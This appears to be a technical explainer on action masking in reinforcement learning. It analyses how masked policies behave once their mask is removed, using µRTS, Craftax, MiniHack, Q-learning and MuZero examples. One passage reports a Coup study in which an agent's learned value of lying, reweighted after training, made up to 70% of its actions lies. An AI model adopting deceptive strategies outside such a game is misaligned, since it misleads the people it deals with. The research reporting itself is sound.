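Lifting the mask does the most damage in states where the policy doesn't strongly favor any action. These include states the agent has rarely visited, where the logits have barely changed during training, and familiar states where the allowed actions lead to nearly the same result.

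An entropy bonus keeps the policy from settling on one action in such states, even after long training. In a task that ends after one action, if the policy maximizes reward plus the bonus, the gap between two valid actions' logits equals the difference in their rewards divided by the bonus's coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.01, a reward difference of 0.06 gives a gap of 6, as in the worked example. A difference of 0.02 gives a gap of 2, or logits of +1 and −1. With 14 forbidden actions at logit 0, the policy would then choose a forbidden action 82% of the time once the mask is removed.

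While the mask is on, a policy loses almost no reward by being undecided between two similar actions. For example, a robot with two equally good routes can take either. If its only other action is driving off a ledge, and the mask has always blocked that action, all three logits are near 0, so the robot drives off the ledge about a third of the time once the mask is removed. Always taking the top-scored action doesn't help, even at a scale of 0.01, because when all three logits are at their starting values, each is equally likely to be the highest.

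### Actions masked in only some states

When an action is masked in only some states, its logit in those states comes from weights trained in the states where it was allowed.

If j is such an action and s′ is a state where the mask blocks it, one plain gradient step with fixed features changes its logit there by

Δz_j(s′) = η · E[π′(j|s) · A(s,j) · φ(s)·φ(s′)]

Here η is the learning rate and E is the average over the visited states s where j is allowed. The dot product φ(s)·φ(s′) determines how much of the change carries over from s to s′. If the two feature vectors have the same length, the share that carries over equals their similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Zabounidis and colleagues derive the same kind of carry-over for unmasked training, where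 trying an invalid action affects the policy in states the agent has not reached yet.

Another invented example, a two-state simplification of Craftax's "descend" action, shows how large the effect can be. On the ladder, the mask allows descend and two moves. In the corridor, it allows only the two moves. All logits start at 0. Training on the ladder raises the logit for descend by 4 and lowers the logit for each move by 2, because going down earns more reward. Training in the corridor raises the logit for the good move by 3 and lowers the logit for the bad one by 3. Each change also applies to the other state, multiplied by the similarity between the two states.

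With a similarity of 0.8, descend's logit in the corridor is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The good move's logit is 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4, and the bad move's is −3 − 0.8 × 2 = −4.6. The gap between the moves is still 6, so the masked policy chooses the good move with probability 0.9975, as in the first example. Without the mask, the agent picks descend 86% of the time, although there is no ladder in the corridor.

| Similarity of the two states | Logit of descend in the corridor | Logit of the good move | Probability of descend, mask lifted |
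|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 95% |

The first row is the same as for an always-masked action with k = 1. As the similarity rises, descend gains on the good move because its own logit goes up and the logits of both moves go down. Corridor training doesn't correct the drop in the moves' logits, because under the mask it only compares the two moves with each other. It restores the gap between them but not their level. Above a similarity of 0.5, descend has the highest logit in the corridor, so an agent that always takes the top-scored action will choose it every time.

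The carry-over can also make a forbidden action less likely. If descend had turned out badly on the ladder, lowering its logit by 4 and raising the logits of the two moves by 2 each, its probability in the corridor would be 0.04% at a similarity of 0.8, about a hundredth of what an always-masked action would get.

Real networks seem to have high similarities. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the features of states where an action was valid with those of states where it was invalid, and found a correlation of about 0.8 to 1.0 throughout masked training. Correlation differs from the similarity in the formula because it subtracts each feature list's average first, but the result suggests that much of what the network learns about an action in valid states carries over to invalid ones.

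Whether the carry-over makes a forbidden action more or less likely depends on how well the action does where the mask allows it. Many masks, including the one for Craftax's descend, allow an action only when it can achieve something. Where the mask allows descend, the agents that Zabounidis and colleagues trained with masks choose it with a probability of about 0.5 to 1.0. Because the agent tries the action only where it works, training never lowers its logit for being useless elsewhere. By contrast, MiniHack's mask always allows "kick", which is necessary only for locked doors, so the agent can learn from experience that kicking usually wastes time.

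None of this happens unless the sometimes-masked action also gets enough updates. If an agent has reached the ladder only a few times by the end of training, the weights for descend are still close to their starting values, so its logit in the corridor is close to that of an always-masked action.

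## What did experiments find when masks were removed?

Two research groups have compared masked agents with and without their masks, and both report worse performance without them. In the µRTS harvesting task, Huang and Ontañón found that agents kept between 43% and 84% of their score. Zabounidis and colleagues report that performance collapsed almost completely in Craftax and MiniHack, but it is not clear that they ran those agents on the full softmax. They also measured the probability that the masked policy assigns to forbidden actions before the mask is applied, which is easier to interpret.

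### The µRTS harvesting test

Huang and Ontañón trained these agents in the same way as the properly masked agents in the comparison with naive masking (500,000 steps, four seeds per map), then ran them without the mask. Of the eight choices in each order, the mask had covered only the unit to command and the unit to attack. The agents learned the other six (the type of action, four directions and what to build) from experience, including their mistakes.

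Removing the mask on attack targets probably made little difference, because the game uses the attack target only when the order is an attack, and attacks earn no reward in this task. The test therefore mostly measures what happens when the agent has to pick out its own units from all the squares on the map.

An order to a square without a valid unit has no effect but uses one of the 200 steps. The environment skips ahead nine frames after each order, which gives the worker time to finish, so agents never lost a step by commanding a busy unit. The table gives averages over the last ten games. The last two columns are calculated by assuming games of 200 steps and two units to command.

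| Map | Score, mask on | Score, mask off | Orders to a square with no valid unit | Orders to someone else's unit | Orders left for own units | The same for random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 33.53 | 63.57 | 17.57 | 119 | 25 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 25.93 | 128.76 | 7.75 | 63 | 4 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 17.32 | 165.12 | 0.52 | 34 | 1.6 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 17.37 | 150.06 | 0.94 | 49 | 0.7 |

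Without the mask, the score fell by 16% on the smallest map and by 57% on the two largest, 16 × 16 and 24 × 24. Huang and Ontañón write that performance gets worse as the map grows, but the drop was no larger on the 24 × 24 map than on the 16 × 16 map, and agents made fewer invalid choices on the larger one. Each map had only four seeds, so small differences between maps are weak evidence.

On the 4 × 4 map, agents without the mask tried to command someone else's unit about 18 times per game, although the mask had blocked the opponent's squares throughout training.

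All of these figures come from one set of runs. Huang and Ontañón published them in a June 2020 preprint and reprinted them unchanged in the 2022 conference paper.

### How much skill survives

Huang and Ontañón conclude that an agent without its mask "still behaves to some extent", and a comparison with random choice supports them. On the 24 × 24 map, an agent that picked squares at random would hit one of its own units less than once per game, while the trained agents did so about 49 times. Training under the mask must have taught the network something about where its units are, though perhaps not very much. The agent's base and worker start in the top left of the map, and the worker shuttles between the base and a nearby mine, so a fixed preference for a few squares could produce a similar result.

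The scores also understate the damage, because masked agents had steps to spare. They finished with exactly 40.00 points on every map, which looks like a ceiling. That is 20 loads of resources at two points each, and only the naively masked agents that crossed the 4 × 4 map exceeded it. On the 16 × 16 map, the unmasked agents earned 17.32 points from about 34 valid orders, or about one point for every two orders. At that rate, 40 points take about 80 orders, so a masked agent can waste the other 120 steps without lowering its score. The loss would probably have been larger in a task where every step counted.

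Wasted time was also the only consequence of an invalid choice. If an invalid choice had ended the game instead, the same policies would have scored close to zero with the same action probabilities. The 4 × 4 agents chose invalid actions in about 41% of their steps, so with the same chance at every step they would have lasted two or three steps on average. The 16 × 16 agents, at 83%, would have lasted little more than one.

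Huang and Ontañón add that agents with the mask removed do significantly better than agents that trained without a mask and were penalized for each invalid choice. They tried penalties of 0, −0.01, −0.1 and −1. A penalty of −0.01 gave the best or joint-best score on every map, so the table uses that one. Invalid choices include both kinds from the previous table.

| Map | Score, mask removed | Score, penalty of −0.01 | Invalid choices, mask removed | Invalid choices, penalty of −0.01 |
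|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 33.53 | 40.00 | 81 | 0.02 |
| 10 × 10 | 25.93 | 0.50 | 137 | 0.00 |
| 16 × 16 | 17.32 | 1.00 | 166 | 0.02 |
| 24 × 24 | 17.37 | 0.50 | 151 | 0.00 |

After their masks were removed, agents trained with masks outscored penalty-trained agents on the three larger maps but not on the 4 × 4 map. On the larger maps, the masked agents had learned to harvest but not which units they could command. The penalty-trained agents had learned to avoid invalid units but hardly ever harvested anything, so outscoring them there shows little. The 4 × 4 map was the only one where both methods taught the task, and the penalty-trained agents did better there without a mask. The best of them scored 40.00 and almost never chose an invalid unit.

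On the 4 × 4 map, agents trained without a mask learned to avoid invalid actions even when the penalty was 0, presumably because those actions wasted time. They scored 30.25 and made only about five invalid choices per game, compared with 81 for agents whose mask was removed after training. On the larger maps, agents trained with neither a mask nor a penalty chose invalid units in 187 to 199 of their 200 steps, which is close to random.

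Difficulty finding any reward to learn from held the penalty-trained agents back on larger maps. On the 10 × 10 map with a penalty of −0.01, they earned their first point after 1.57% of training, compared with 0.05% for masked agents. The paper's text gives 3.43% for this case, but its results table lists that figure under the penalty of −1.

### Checking the counts against the softmax formula

The counts also allow a rough check of the earlier calculation, in which two allowed actions had logits of +3 and −3 and all forbidden actions had logits of 0. The figures in the measured column are based on an assumed game length of 200 steps.

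| Map | Forbidden squares | Invalid choices, calculated | Invalid choices, measured | Own squares together vs. an average forbidden square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 14 | 41% | 41% | 21 times as likely |
| 10 × 10 | 98 | 83% | 68% | 46 times |
| 16 × 16 | 254 | 93% | 83% | 53 times |
| 24 × 24 | 574 | 97% | 76% | 186 times |

The calculation matches the measured share exactly on the 4 × 4 map only by chance, because its logits were invented. Over the first three maps, the measured share rises with the number of forbidden squares, as the formula predicts, but more slowly. From the smallest map to the largest, the number of forbidden squares grows 41-fold, while the ratio of invalid to valid choices grows only about 4.5-fold. Each forbidden square must therefore have been much less likely to be chosen, relative to the agent's own units, on the largest map.

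The larger network's initial weights may be part of the reason, because they are shorter and so keep the forbidden logits closer to zero. Assuming a feature length of 10, as before, this explains a factor of about 1.4 out of the total factor of 9.

The worker's route may explain more. When the worker stands on a square, the mask allows that square and the network learns from choosing it. Some of that learning carries over to states where the worker is elsewhere, so the network should be more likely to choose squares along the route than squares the worker never visits. The route covers a good part of the 14 forbidden squares on a 4 × 4 map but a tiny part of the 574 on a 24 × 24 map. Huang and Ontañón did not count invalid choices by square, so their data can't confirm this. They also used a different network for each map size, which could change the logits in other ways.

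The timing of the improvement fits the derivation better. The table shows how much training the agents needed to reach 40 points with and without the mask.

| Map | Share of training needed, mask on | Share of training needed, mask off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 8.67% | 76.42% |
| 10 × 10 | 11.13% | 94.15% |
| 16 × 16 | 11.47% | not reached |
| 24 × 24 | 18.38% | not reached |

On the 4 × 4 map, masked agents reached the threshold after about 43,000 steps, but took about 382,000 when scored without the mask. Between those points, the masked score no longer reflected progress, but training was still raising the logits of good actions above those of forbidden ones. This slowly reduced the forbidden actions' share of probability, as the softmax formula predicts. The final scores without the mask were 33.53 and 25.93, below the threshold, so some runs either never reached it or fell back afterwards.

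Huang and Ontañón do not report a run in which the agent always took its top-scored action. Such a run could have eliminated most invalid choices if the agent's own units had the highest logits, but it could also have left the agent repeating one useless order.

### Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues trained for much longer, with a billion steps in Craftax and Craftax-Classic and 200 million in Corridor-5, a MiniHack level with five rooms. They used three kinds of policy network. PPO-MLP has no memory of earlier steps, PPO-RNN has recurrent memory, and PPO-Hybrid combines a transformer layer with five layers of a different sequence model. For each combination of environment and network, they trained four seeds and tested each on 10,240 episodes, with the agent sampling its actions.

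Every agent was scored under two conditions, called ground-truth masks and predicted masks. The table shows the agents trained with only a mask.

| Network | Craftax, true mask | Craftax, "predicted" | Craftax-Classic, true mask | Craftax-Classic, "predicted" | Corridor-5, true mask | Corridor-5, "predicted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-MLP | 30.4 | −0.9 | 19.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| PPO-RNN | 38.3 | −0.9 | 20.4 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
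| PPO-Hybrid | 45.6 | −0.9 | 18.9 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The highest possible score is 226 in Craftax and 22 in Craftax-Classic. In Corridor-5, an agent earns 1 point for reaching the staircase. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the drop to removing the mask, and conclude that without it the agent cannot tell when to open a door.

### What the "predicted" scores measure

A predicted mask comes from a classifier, an extra output that learns during training to estimate whether each action is valid. An action stays available if the estimate is above 0.5. Some of the agents in the study had such a classifier, but the agents in the table above did not. The paper does not explain what replaced the classifier when those agents were tested.

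If these agents ran on their full softmax, the scores measure what happens when the mask is removed. But the test may have used the output of an untrained classifier or some default mask. In that case the agents were still running under an incorrect mask, which could have blocked the actions they needed most. The main text suggests the full softmax, because it describes the masks as removed. The appendix suggests a missing or meaningless prediction, because it attributes the collapse to the lack of a classifier.

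The agents trained without any mask also had no classifier, and they score the same in both conditions, with 26.9 in Craftax for PPO-MLP, 36.7 for PPO-RNN and 43.9 for PPO-Hybrid. An untrained classifier would almost certainly have changed those scores, so "predicted" must mean here either that no mask was used or that Zabounidis and colleagues entered a single result twice. Treating the masked-only agents the same way would be natural, which suggests that they used the full softmax, but the matching scores don't prove it.

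The score of −0.9 matches that of an agent that loses nine health points and achieves nothing, because in both versions of Craftax each lost health point subtracts 0.1 and each achievement adds at least 1. The standard deviation across seeds rounds to zero, and the result is nearly the same for all three networks. Even a clumsy player should occasionally collect some wood, so these agents were doing almost nothing useful.

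A full softmax could produce that behavior. Invalid actions in Craftax have no effect, so an agent that keeps choosing them stands still until hunger, thirst or a monster kills it. The same carry-over as with "descend" could happen with crafting an iron pickaxe, for example, because the mask allows it only when the agent has the materials and doesn't yet own a pickaxe that good. If enough of the logit's increase carries over to other states, the agent will try to craft a pickaxe at nearly every step. A wrong mask that blocked movement or gathering would also leave the agent standing still, so the score is consistent with either explanation.

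The Corridor-5 results are ambiguous for a different reason. A score of 0.3 could mean that the agent got stuck in about 70% of episodes. But by default, MiniHack also subtracts 0.01 for each invalid action that uses no game time. If the test scores include that penalty, an agent that reaches the staircase every time after 70 invalid attempts also scores 0.3. Agents with the mask finish in roughly 50 to 120 steps and an episode lasts up to 1,000, so an agent could waste more than 80% of its steps and still have time to reach the staircase.

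The abstract of Zabounidis and colleagues' version for the August 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference does not settle the question, and searches turned up no public code that would. The fall from 45.6 to −0.9 shows that masked-only agents fail badly in this test, but it does not establish the effect of running a masked policy on its full softmax.

### The probability of "descend" underneath the mask

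Zabounidis and colleagues also tracked the probability that PPO-Hybrid gave to "descend" during the first 200 million steps of Craftax training, both in states where the action was valid and in states where it wasn't. In the invalid states, the masked agents gave it a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5. This must come from the full softmax, before masking, because the mask would make it zero. The "predicted" scores may measure something different.

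An untrained policy that spreads its probability evenly over Craftax's 43 actions gives each one about 0.023. In states where "descend" does nothing, training under the mask therefore made it 13 to 22 times as likely as it was at the start. This is the carry-over derived earlier for actions that are masked only in some states.

The network's features are further evidence for the same cause. Over the same period, features of states where "descend" was valid had a correlation of about 0.75 to 0.85 with features of states where it was invalid. The observation includes the type of every visible tile, so the network could have told these states apart. Adding the classifier to masked training (covered in a later section) lowered the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.7 and lowered the probability of "descend" in invalid states. This makes it more likely that the similar features cause the problem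 rather than just accompany it.

At a probability of 0.3 to 0.5, "descend" alone would waste a third to a half of the agent's steps, so everything else would take about 1.4 to 2 times as long. That would seriously hurt the agent in a game where it must keep eating and drinking, but it seems unlikely to reduce a score of 45.6 to −0.9 by itself. Other invalid actions would have to take most of the remaining probability, or "descend" would have to become much more likely later in training. The measurement can't rule out either, since it covers only one action, one type of network and the first fifth of training.

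In Craftax, a single forbidden action received 30 to 50% of the probability. In µRTS, an average forbidden square received only about 2.9% on the 4 × 4 map and 0.13% on the 24 × 24 map, and the agents' trouble came from the number of such squares. Most forbidden squares in µRTS are places where the agent never has a unit, so training gave it no reason to prefer them, whereas "descend" is one of the most valuable actions in Craftax whenever the mask allows it. To judge which mask entries are risky to remove, an operator should check how valuable each action is where it is allowed, as well as how many actions the mask blocks.

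### Other tests

Searches covering 2023 to 2026 found no replication of either experiment and no other scores from before and after removing a mask that encodes an environment's rules. Related work mostly compares training methods. Zabounidis and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hou and co-workers, which compared masked algorithms in real-time strategy games, as evidence that masking beats penalties by more than 50%. Stable-Baselines3 Contrib published µRTS harvesting runs of 600,000 steps on a 4 × 4 map and 1.5 million on a 10 × 10 map, each with three seeds. Those runs compare agents trained with and without masks, so they don't show how a masked agent performs after its mask is removed.

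## What would the policy have learned without the mask?

An agent that trains without a mask can try an invalid action, see that it fails, and lower the action's score. An agent trained with a mask never gets that evidence. Gathering the evidence takes training time, though, and can also lower the action's score in the few states where the agent needs that action.

### Penalties for invalid choices

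The table gives the final scores of the µRTS agents that Huang and Ontañón trained without a mask, for each penalty they tried. Agents with a mask scored 40 on every map.

| Map | No penalty | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Without a mask, agents solved only the 4 × 4 map, and the size of the penalty for invalid actions mattered even there. Agents reached 40 points after 14% of training with a penalty of 0.01, after 36% with no penalty, and after 51% with a penalty of 0.1. The average score of 30.00 with the 0.1 penalty would fit three runs that scored 40 and one that scored 0. With a penalty of 1, agents earned a first point early in training but were scoring 0 by the end.

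On the three smaller maps, the agents with a penalty of 1 learned to give no orders to invalid squares, but they still harvested almost nothing. An agent can avoid every penalty by ordering its base, which never moves, to do nothing. Huang and Ontañón did not record which unit the agents chose, but this behavior would explain why the agents avoided invalid orders yet harvested so little.

The sizes of the penalties and rewards make such a habit likely. On the 24 × 24 map, an agent that picks squares at random makes about 199 invalid choices in a 200-step game. With a penalty of 0.01 per invalid choice, it loses about 2 points per game, as much as it earns by harvesting one load and bringing it home. With a penalty of 1, it loses about 199 points. The training code also rescales rewards by the size of recent returns, so a large penalty shrinks the reward for harvesting.

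Huang and Ontañón write that penalized agents sometimes struggle to find even their first reward, but the delay in their experiments was short. In every setting on every map, the first reward came within 3.5% of training, or about 17,000 steps. On the 16 × 16 map it came after about 2,000 steps, slightly sooner than on the 4 × 4 map. The agents failed later on the larger maps because rewards stayed too rare to teach harvesting before the agents had learned to play safe.

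Leaving out the penalty did not help on the larger maps. On the 10 × 10 map, agents trained without one sent about 103 of their 200 orders per game to units they did not own. Such units occupy only a handful of the 100 squares, so choosing at random would have produced far fewer of these orders. The average would be about this high if two of the four runs had each settled on one useless square. When rewards are this rare and mistakes carry no penalty, almost nothing moves a policy away from such a square.

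### Valid-action suppression

Training lowers the scores of invalid actions even when there is no penalty, because a wasted step delays every later reward. Suppose an invalid action changes nothing and earns nothing. The agent is then in the same state one step later, so Q(s,a) = γV(s), where γ is the discount factor, and the advantage is

A(s,a) = γV(s) − V(s) = −(1 − γ)V(s)

With a discount of 0.99 and a state worth 10 points, an action that does nothing has an advantage of −0.1. In Craftax, the game also continues while the agent does nothing, so hunger and monsters can lower the advantage further.

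Lowering the action's score is correct in states where the action is invalid. But the action's weights are the same in every state, so its score also falls where the action is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues call this valid action suppression. The reverse happened in the masked "descend" example, where success on the ladder raised the score in the corridor.

Their Theorem 1 concerns an action a and a state s* where a is valid but which the agent has not yet visited. All n actions start with probability 1/n in s*. After T updates,

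π_T(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

K_T is the total suppression, the sum over all T updates of

κ = η φ(s*) · E[π(a|s) |A(s,a)| φ(s)]

Here η is the learning rate and E is the average over the states the agent visits. Each update therefore lowers the action's logit in s* by an amount that depends on how often the policy picks the action elsewhere, how badly it does there, and how similar the features of those states are to those of s*. With 43 actions and a total suppression of 5, the bound is 0.00016, compared with 0.023 at the start.

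The proof has three steps. First, the average policy-gradient push on an action's logit in a visited state is π(a|s)A(s,a), which is negative for an invalid action. Second, the shared features carry that push to s*, so the logit there falls by K_T in total. Third, the changes in all n logits sum to zero, so the average of the exponentials of those changes is at least 1. The softmax denominator is therefore at least n times what each action contributed to it at the start, which gives the bound.

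One of the theorem's two conditions is that the invalid action must be strictly worse than the best valid one in every visited state. This fails in some ordinary Craftax states. While the agent sleeps, the only valid action is to do nothing, and an invalid action also does nothing, so the two are equally good. These exceptions are harmless because a state where the two are equal adds no push against the invalid action.

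The other condition, alignment, is that the features of s* have a positive dot product with the weighted average of the features in visited states. Many networks meet this condition almost automatically. The last hidden layer of PPO-Hybrid, the network behind the measurements below, uses a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its features are therefore never negative, so the dot product is positive unless no feature is active in both. A bias for each action also pushes in the same direction, because all states share it.

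### The staircase corridor

Zabounidis and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a corridor that ends at a staircase. The agent starts by giving all actions equal probability. In the corridor, moving right is good and "descend" does nothing, so training raises the score for "right" and lowers the others. By the time the agent reaches the staircase, where it needs to descend, that action has become unlikely.

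The example needs a reward somewhere along the corridor, which the illustration leaves out. If the only reward lies beyond the stairs and the agent has never been there, its data contain no reason to prefer "right" to "descend". The two actions then look equally good, so the gap is zero and there is no suppression. Craftax avoids this problem by rewarding early achievements such as collecting wood. The MiniHack experiments add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

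In Craftax states where "descend" was valid, such as when the agent stood on a ladder, unmasked PPO-Hybrid agents initially chose it with probability 0.023. That probability fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In Corridor-5, the probability of opening a door fell from about 0.09 to below 0.001, and masking prevented the decline in both environments.

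An appendix shows a milder curve for "descend", which fell below 0.001 within 100 million frames and recovered at around 125 to 150 million. The agents that recovered in the appendix also had the validity classifier, so the two curves need not match.

Zabounidis and colleagues also report weaker evidence of collapse. Early in training, their unmasked agents chose valid actions in fewer than 15% of steps, but an untrained agent choosing at random would also do so in only 12 to 19%. The agents had therefore not yet learned to avoid invalid actions in general, and training seems not to have pushed the probabilities of most other invalid actions as low as that of "descend".

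Suppression slowed these agents' learning more than it lowered their final scores. Zabounidis and colleagues write that the delay uses up most of the training budget in environments with rare rewards, but a delay of 100 million frames is a tenth of their billion-frame Craftax runs. By the end, the unmasked agents scored 4% to 12% below masked agents that still had their masks. The unmasked agents needed no mask at test time, whereas the masked agents' scores collapsed without one.

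### How fast the probability falls

The theorem's bound is exponential in the total suppression K_T, and Zabounidis and colleagues describe the result as exponential decay. The decay would be exponential over time only if each update added about the same amount to K_T. But κ contains π(a|s), so as the action becomes less likely, the agent tries it less often and each update adds less.

A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose the visited states and s* have the same features, the action's advantage stays fixed at −A, and the other logits don't change. Write p for the action's probability and g for the squared length of the feature vector. Each plain gradient step lowers the logit by ηgAp, which lowers a small probability p by about ηgAp². The quantity 1/p therefore rises by about ηgA at every step, whatever the value of p. Since it starts at n,

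p_T ≈ 1 / (n + ηgAT)

The probability eventually falls in proportion to 1/T, not exponentially. The total suppression in this case is ln(1 + ηgAT/n), which grows only logarithmically with T. Substituting it into the theorem's bound gives the same formula, so the theorem holds here.

In real training, the other logits also change. As the logit for "right" rises, it lowers the probability of "descend" further. In a one-state task with one good action and n − 1 equally bad ones, 1/p, where p is the probability of a given bad action, grows about n times as fast in the long run as it would if the other logits stayed fixed. The probability still falls as 1/T.

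| Probability of "descend" | Value of 1/p | Time needed, as a multiple of the time to reach 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.023 | 43 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 10 |

Under exponential decay, each tenfold fall would take the same time as the one before.

Adam can change this. Under the simplified Adam, which moves every weight at the same speed, the logit falls at a steady rate, so the probability does decay exponentially. The paper's hyperparameters don't include an optimizer, but PPO usually runs with Adam, while Theorem 1 assumes plain gradient steps. The experiments may therefore have shown exponential decay because of Adam, which the proof doesn't cover.

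The size of the fall doesn't settle the question. PPO-Hybrid takes about 12,000 gradient steps in 50 million frames, at a learning rate of 0.0002. For plain steps to raise 1/p by 10,000 in that time, gA has to be about 4,000 in the simple case, or about 95 if the rising score of a single good action speeds up the fall by the full factor of 43. A layer with 256 features of about 1 each has g = 256, so with advantages of around 1, plain steps would be far too slow in the simple case but fast enough in the other. Simplified Adam would need only about a hundred steps if the gradient always pointed the same way.

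The gradient on an action's logit won't always point the same way. Most of the evidence against an action comes from the steps in which the agent tries it. At a probability of 0.0001, a batch of 131,072 steps contains about 13 tries of "descend", and at 0.000001 there is about one try in every eight batches. Between tries, the gradient is mostly noise, and Adam's rescaling makes the noise larger.

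Plotting 1/p against the number of updates would show which kind of decay occurs, because 1/T decay gives a straight line. Zabounidis and colleagues instead argue that the bound is tight in practice because the features of different states stay correlated. This correlation supports the alignment condition, but the gap between the bound and the measured probability also depends on K_T, which they don't report.

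The same arithmetic fits the recovery. Once the agent reaches ladders often enough, "descend" has a positive advantage there, and with plain steps 1/p falls at a steady rate. If 1/p starts at 10,000, the probability reaches 0.001 after 90% of the recovery time and 0.01 after 99%. It therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, as the appendix curve does. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the rise to the network learning to tell ladders from other places, since the correlation between the two sets of features fell from about 0.75 to 0.3 at the same time. Both effects may have contributed.

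### The entropy floor

An entropy bonus should protect a suppressed action, and Zabounidis and colleagues derive a lower limit for the action's final probability,

exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

where r_max is the largest reward in one step and β is the entropy coefficient. With a largest reward of 1, a coefficient of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, the limit is e^(−10,000), a decimal with more than 4,000 zeros before its first other digit. PPO-Hybrid's settings of 0.002 and 0.999 give e^(−500,000). These limits allow any probability that could occur in practice, so they offer no protection.

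The limit is this low because the derivation assumes the worst possible advantage, equal in size to the largest reward at every step forever. A wasted step usually lowers the return by far less. The reduction was 0.1 in the earlier example. In a one-step task with that loss and a bonus coefficient of 0.01, the bonus would balance the loss at a logit gap of 10, leaving the invalid action about 0.00005 times as probable as the best one. PPO implementations often rescale rewards and advantages, which raises or lowers this level.

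The argument for the limit also has a gap. It relies on the entropy bonus growing stronger in s* as the action becomes less likely there, but the agent hasn't visited s*, so training never computes a bonus for it. The bonus can stop the decline only indirectly, by keeping the action's probability up in the visited states. Once the upward and downward updates in those states balance, they have little further effect on the action's probability in s*.

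### Q-learning with a mask

Policy-gradient methods learn scores that matter only relative to each other. Q-learning learns an estimate of Q(s,a) for every action and usually takes the action with the highest one. After each step it moves the estimate for the action it took towards a target,

r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. A mask has to act in two places: when the agent chooses an action, and when the program takes the maximum.

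If the mask always blocks an action, training never directly updates that action's value estimate. In a table with one entry per state and action, the entry keeps its starting value. In a neural network, the estimate drifts as the shared features change, but the agent has no experience of the action to correct it. Once the mask is removed, the agent includes this arbitrary number when it takes the maximum over actions.

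Whether the agent picks the forbidden action depends on how that action's starting value compares with the values of the allowed actions. If it starts at 0, the agent ignores it in a game where the best allowed action is worth 5 points. In a task that deducts 1 point per step, with the goal ten steps away, the best allowed action is worth about −10, so the agent picks the forbidden action every time. The overall level of reward has no such effect in a masked policy-gradient agent, because the logits follow advantages.

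The problem gets worse as the number of forbidden actions grows. If each forbidden estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 14 errors is about 1.7 on average, and the largest of 574 is about 3.1. Taking the maximum selects the most overrated action, even if the error in a typical estimate is small.

Leaving the mask out of the training target makes the value estimates wrong even while the mask still restricts the agent's actions. If the best allowed action in s′ is worth 5 and a forbidden one has an estimate of 8, the target for the previous action is about 3 points too high, and the error spreads backwards to earlier states. An unmasked agent would soon try the overrated action and learn its real value, but the mask prevents this. Researchers who train agents on a fixed set of recorded data call this problem extrapolation error, because the maximum over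 all actions includes some that never appear in the data.

The convergence proofs for Q-learning don't cover forbidden actions either. *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) proves that a masked form of Q-learning converges if the step sizes for every state-action pair sum to infinity, which requires updating every pair infinitely often. A mask that always blocks an action prevents those updates.

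The mask in Keane and colleagues' paper selects parts of the reward and doesn't block actions, although Zabounidis and colleagues cite the paper alongside work on action masks. Keane and colleagues trained agents to play Coup, a card game in which players may lie about their cards, and had the network estimate separate values for winning, challenging, lying and baiting opponents into false challenges. A weight for each part decides how much it counts when the agent chooses an action. The theorem covers only the weighted total, so it doesn't establish anything about parts with a weight of 0.

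Keane and colleagues trained an agent that chose its actions only by their value for winning, but its network also learned the value of lying. When they raised the weight for lying from 0 to 1 after training, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and it won less often. A weight below 0 brought lying close to zero with little effect on the win rate. Unlike the estimate for a forbidden action, though, the network's estimates for lying came from actions that the agent had taken.

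### MuZero and legal moves

MuZero learns to play board games and video games without a program that simulates the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it searches ahead by predicting the results of sequences of moves with a learned model of the game. Before each move in a board game, it runs 800 simulations and chooses a move according to how often they pass through each possible move.

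AlphaZero masked illegal moves at every point in the search, but its successor MuZero masks them only at the root, the actual position on the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

MuZero uses a cross-entropy loss to train its policy to match the share of search visits each move received. For any move i, the derivative of this loss with respect to the logit is p_i − v_i, where p_i is the network's probability and v_i is the share of visits. The mask at the root keeps illegal moves from getting any visits, so their v_i is 0 and every update lowers their logits in proportion to p_i.

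Naive masking in PPO applies a similar update to a forbidden logit, but multiplies it by an advantage that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the updates average to nearly zero. In MuZero the update always lowers the logit, so the policy learns to avoid illegal moves without ever playing one. Since each update shrinks with the move's probability, plain gradient steps would again make that probability fall as about 1/T in the simple case.

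The same rule applies to legal moves that the search ignored, because their visit share is also 0. So the network learns which moves its search tends to choose, with no separate signal for which moves are legal. A bad legal move and an illegal one can end up with equally low probabilities.

Such a low probability would matter if someone removed the mask at the root. The search scores each move by adding an exploration term, proportional to the network's probability, to the move's estimated value. After 800 simulations, a move with a probability of 0.0001 that the search has never visited has an exploration term of about 0.004, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. In familiar positions the search would almost never examine it. In this respect, removing the mask should do less harm to MuZero than to a policy trained with masked PPO, because masked PPO doesn't push down the logits of forbidden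 moves.

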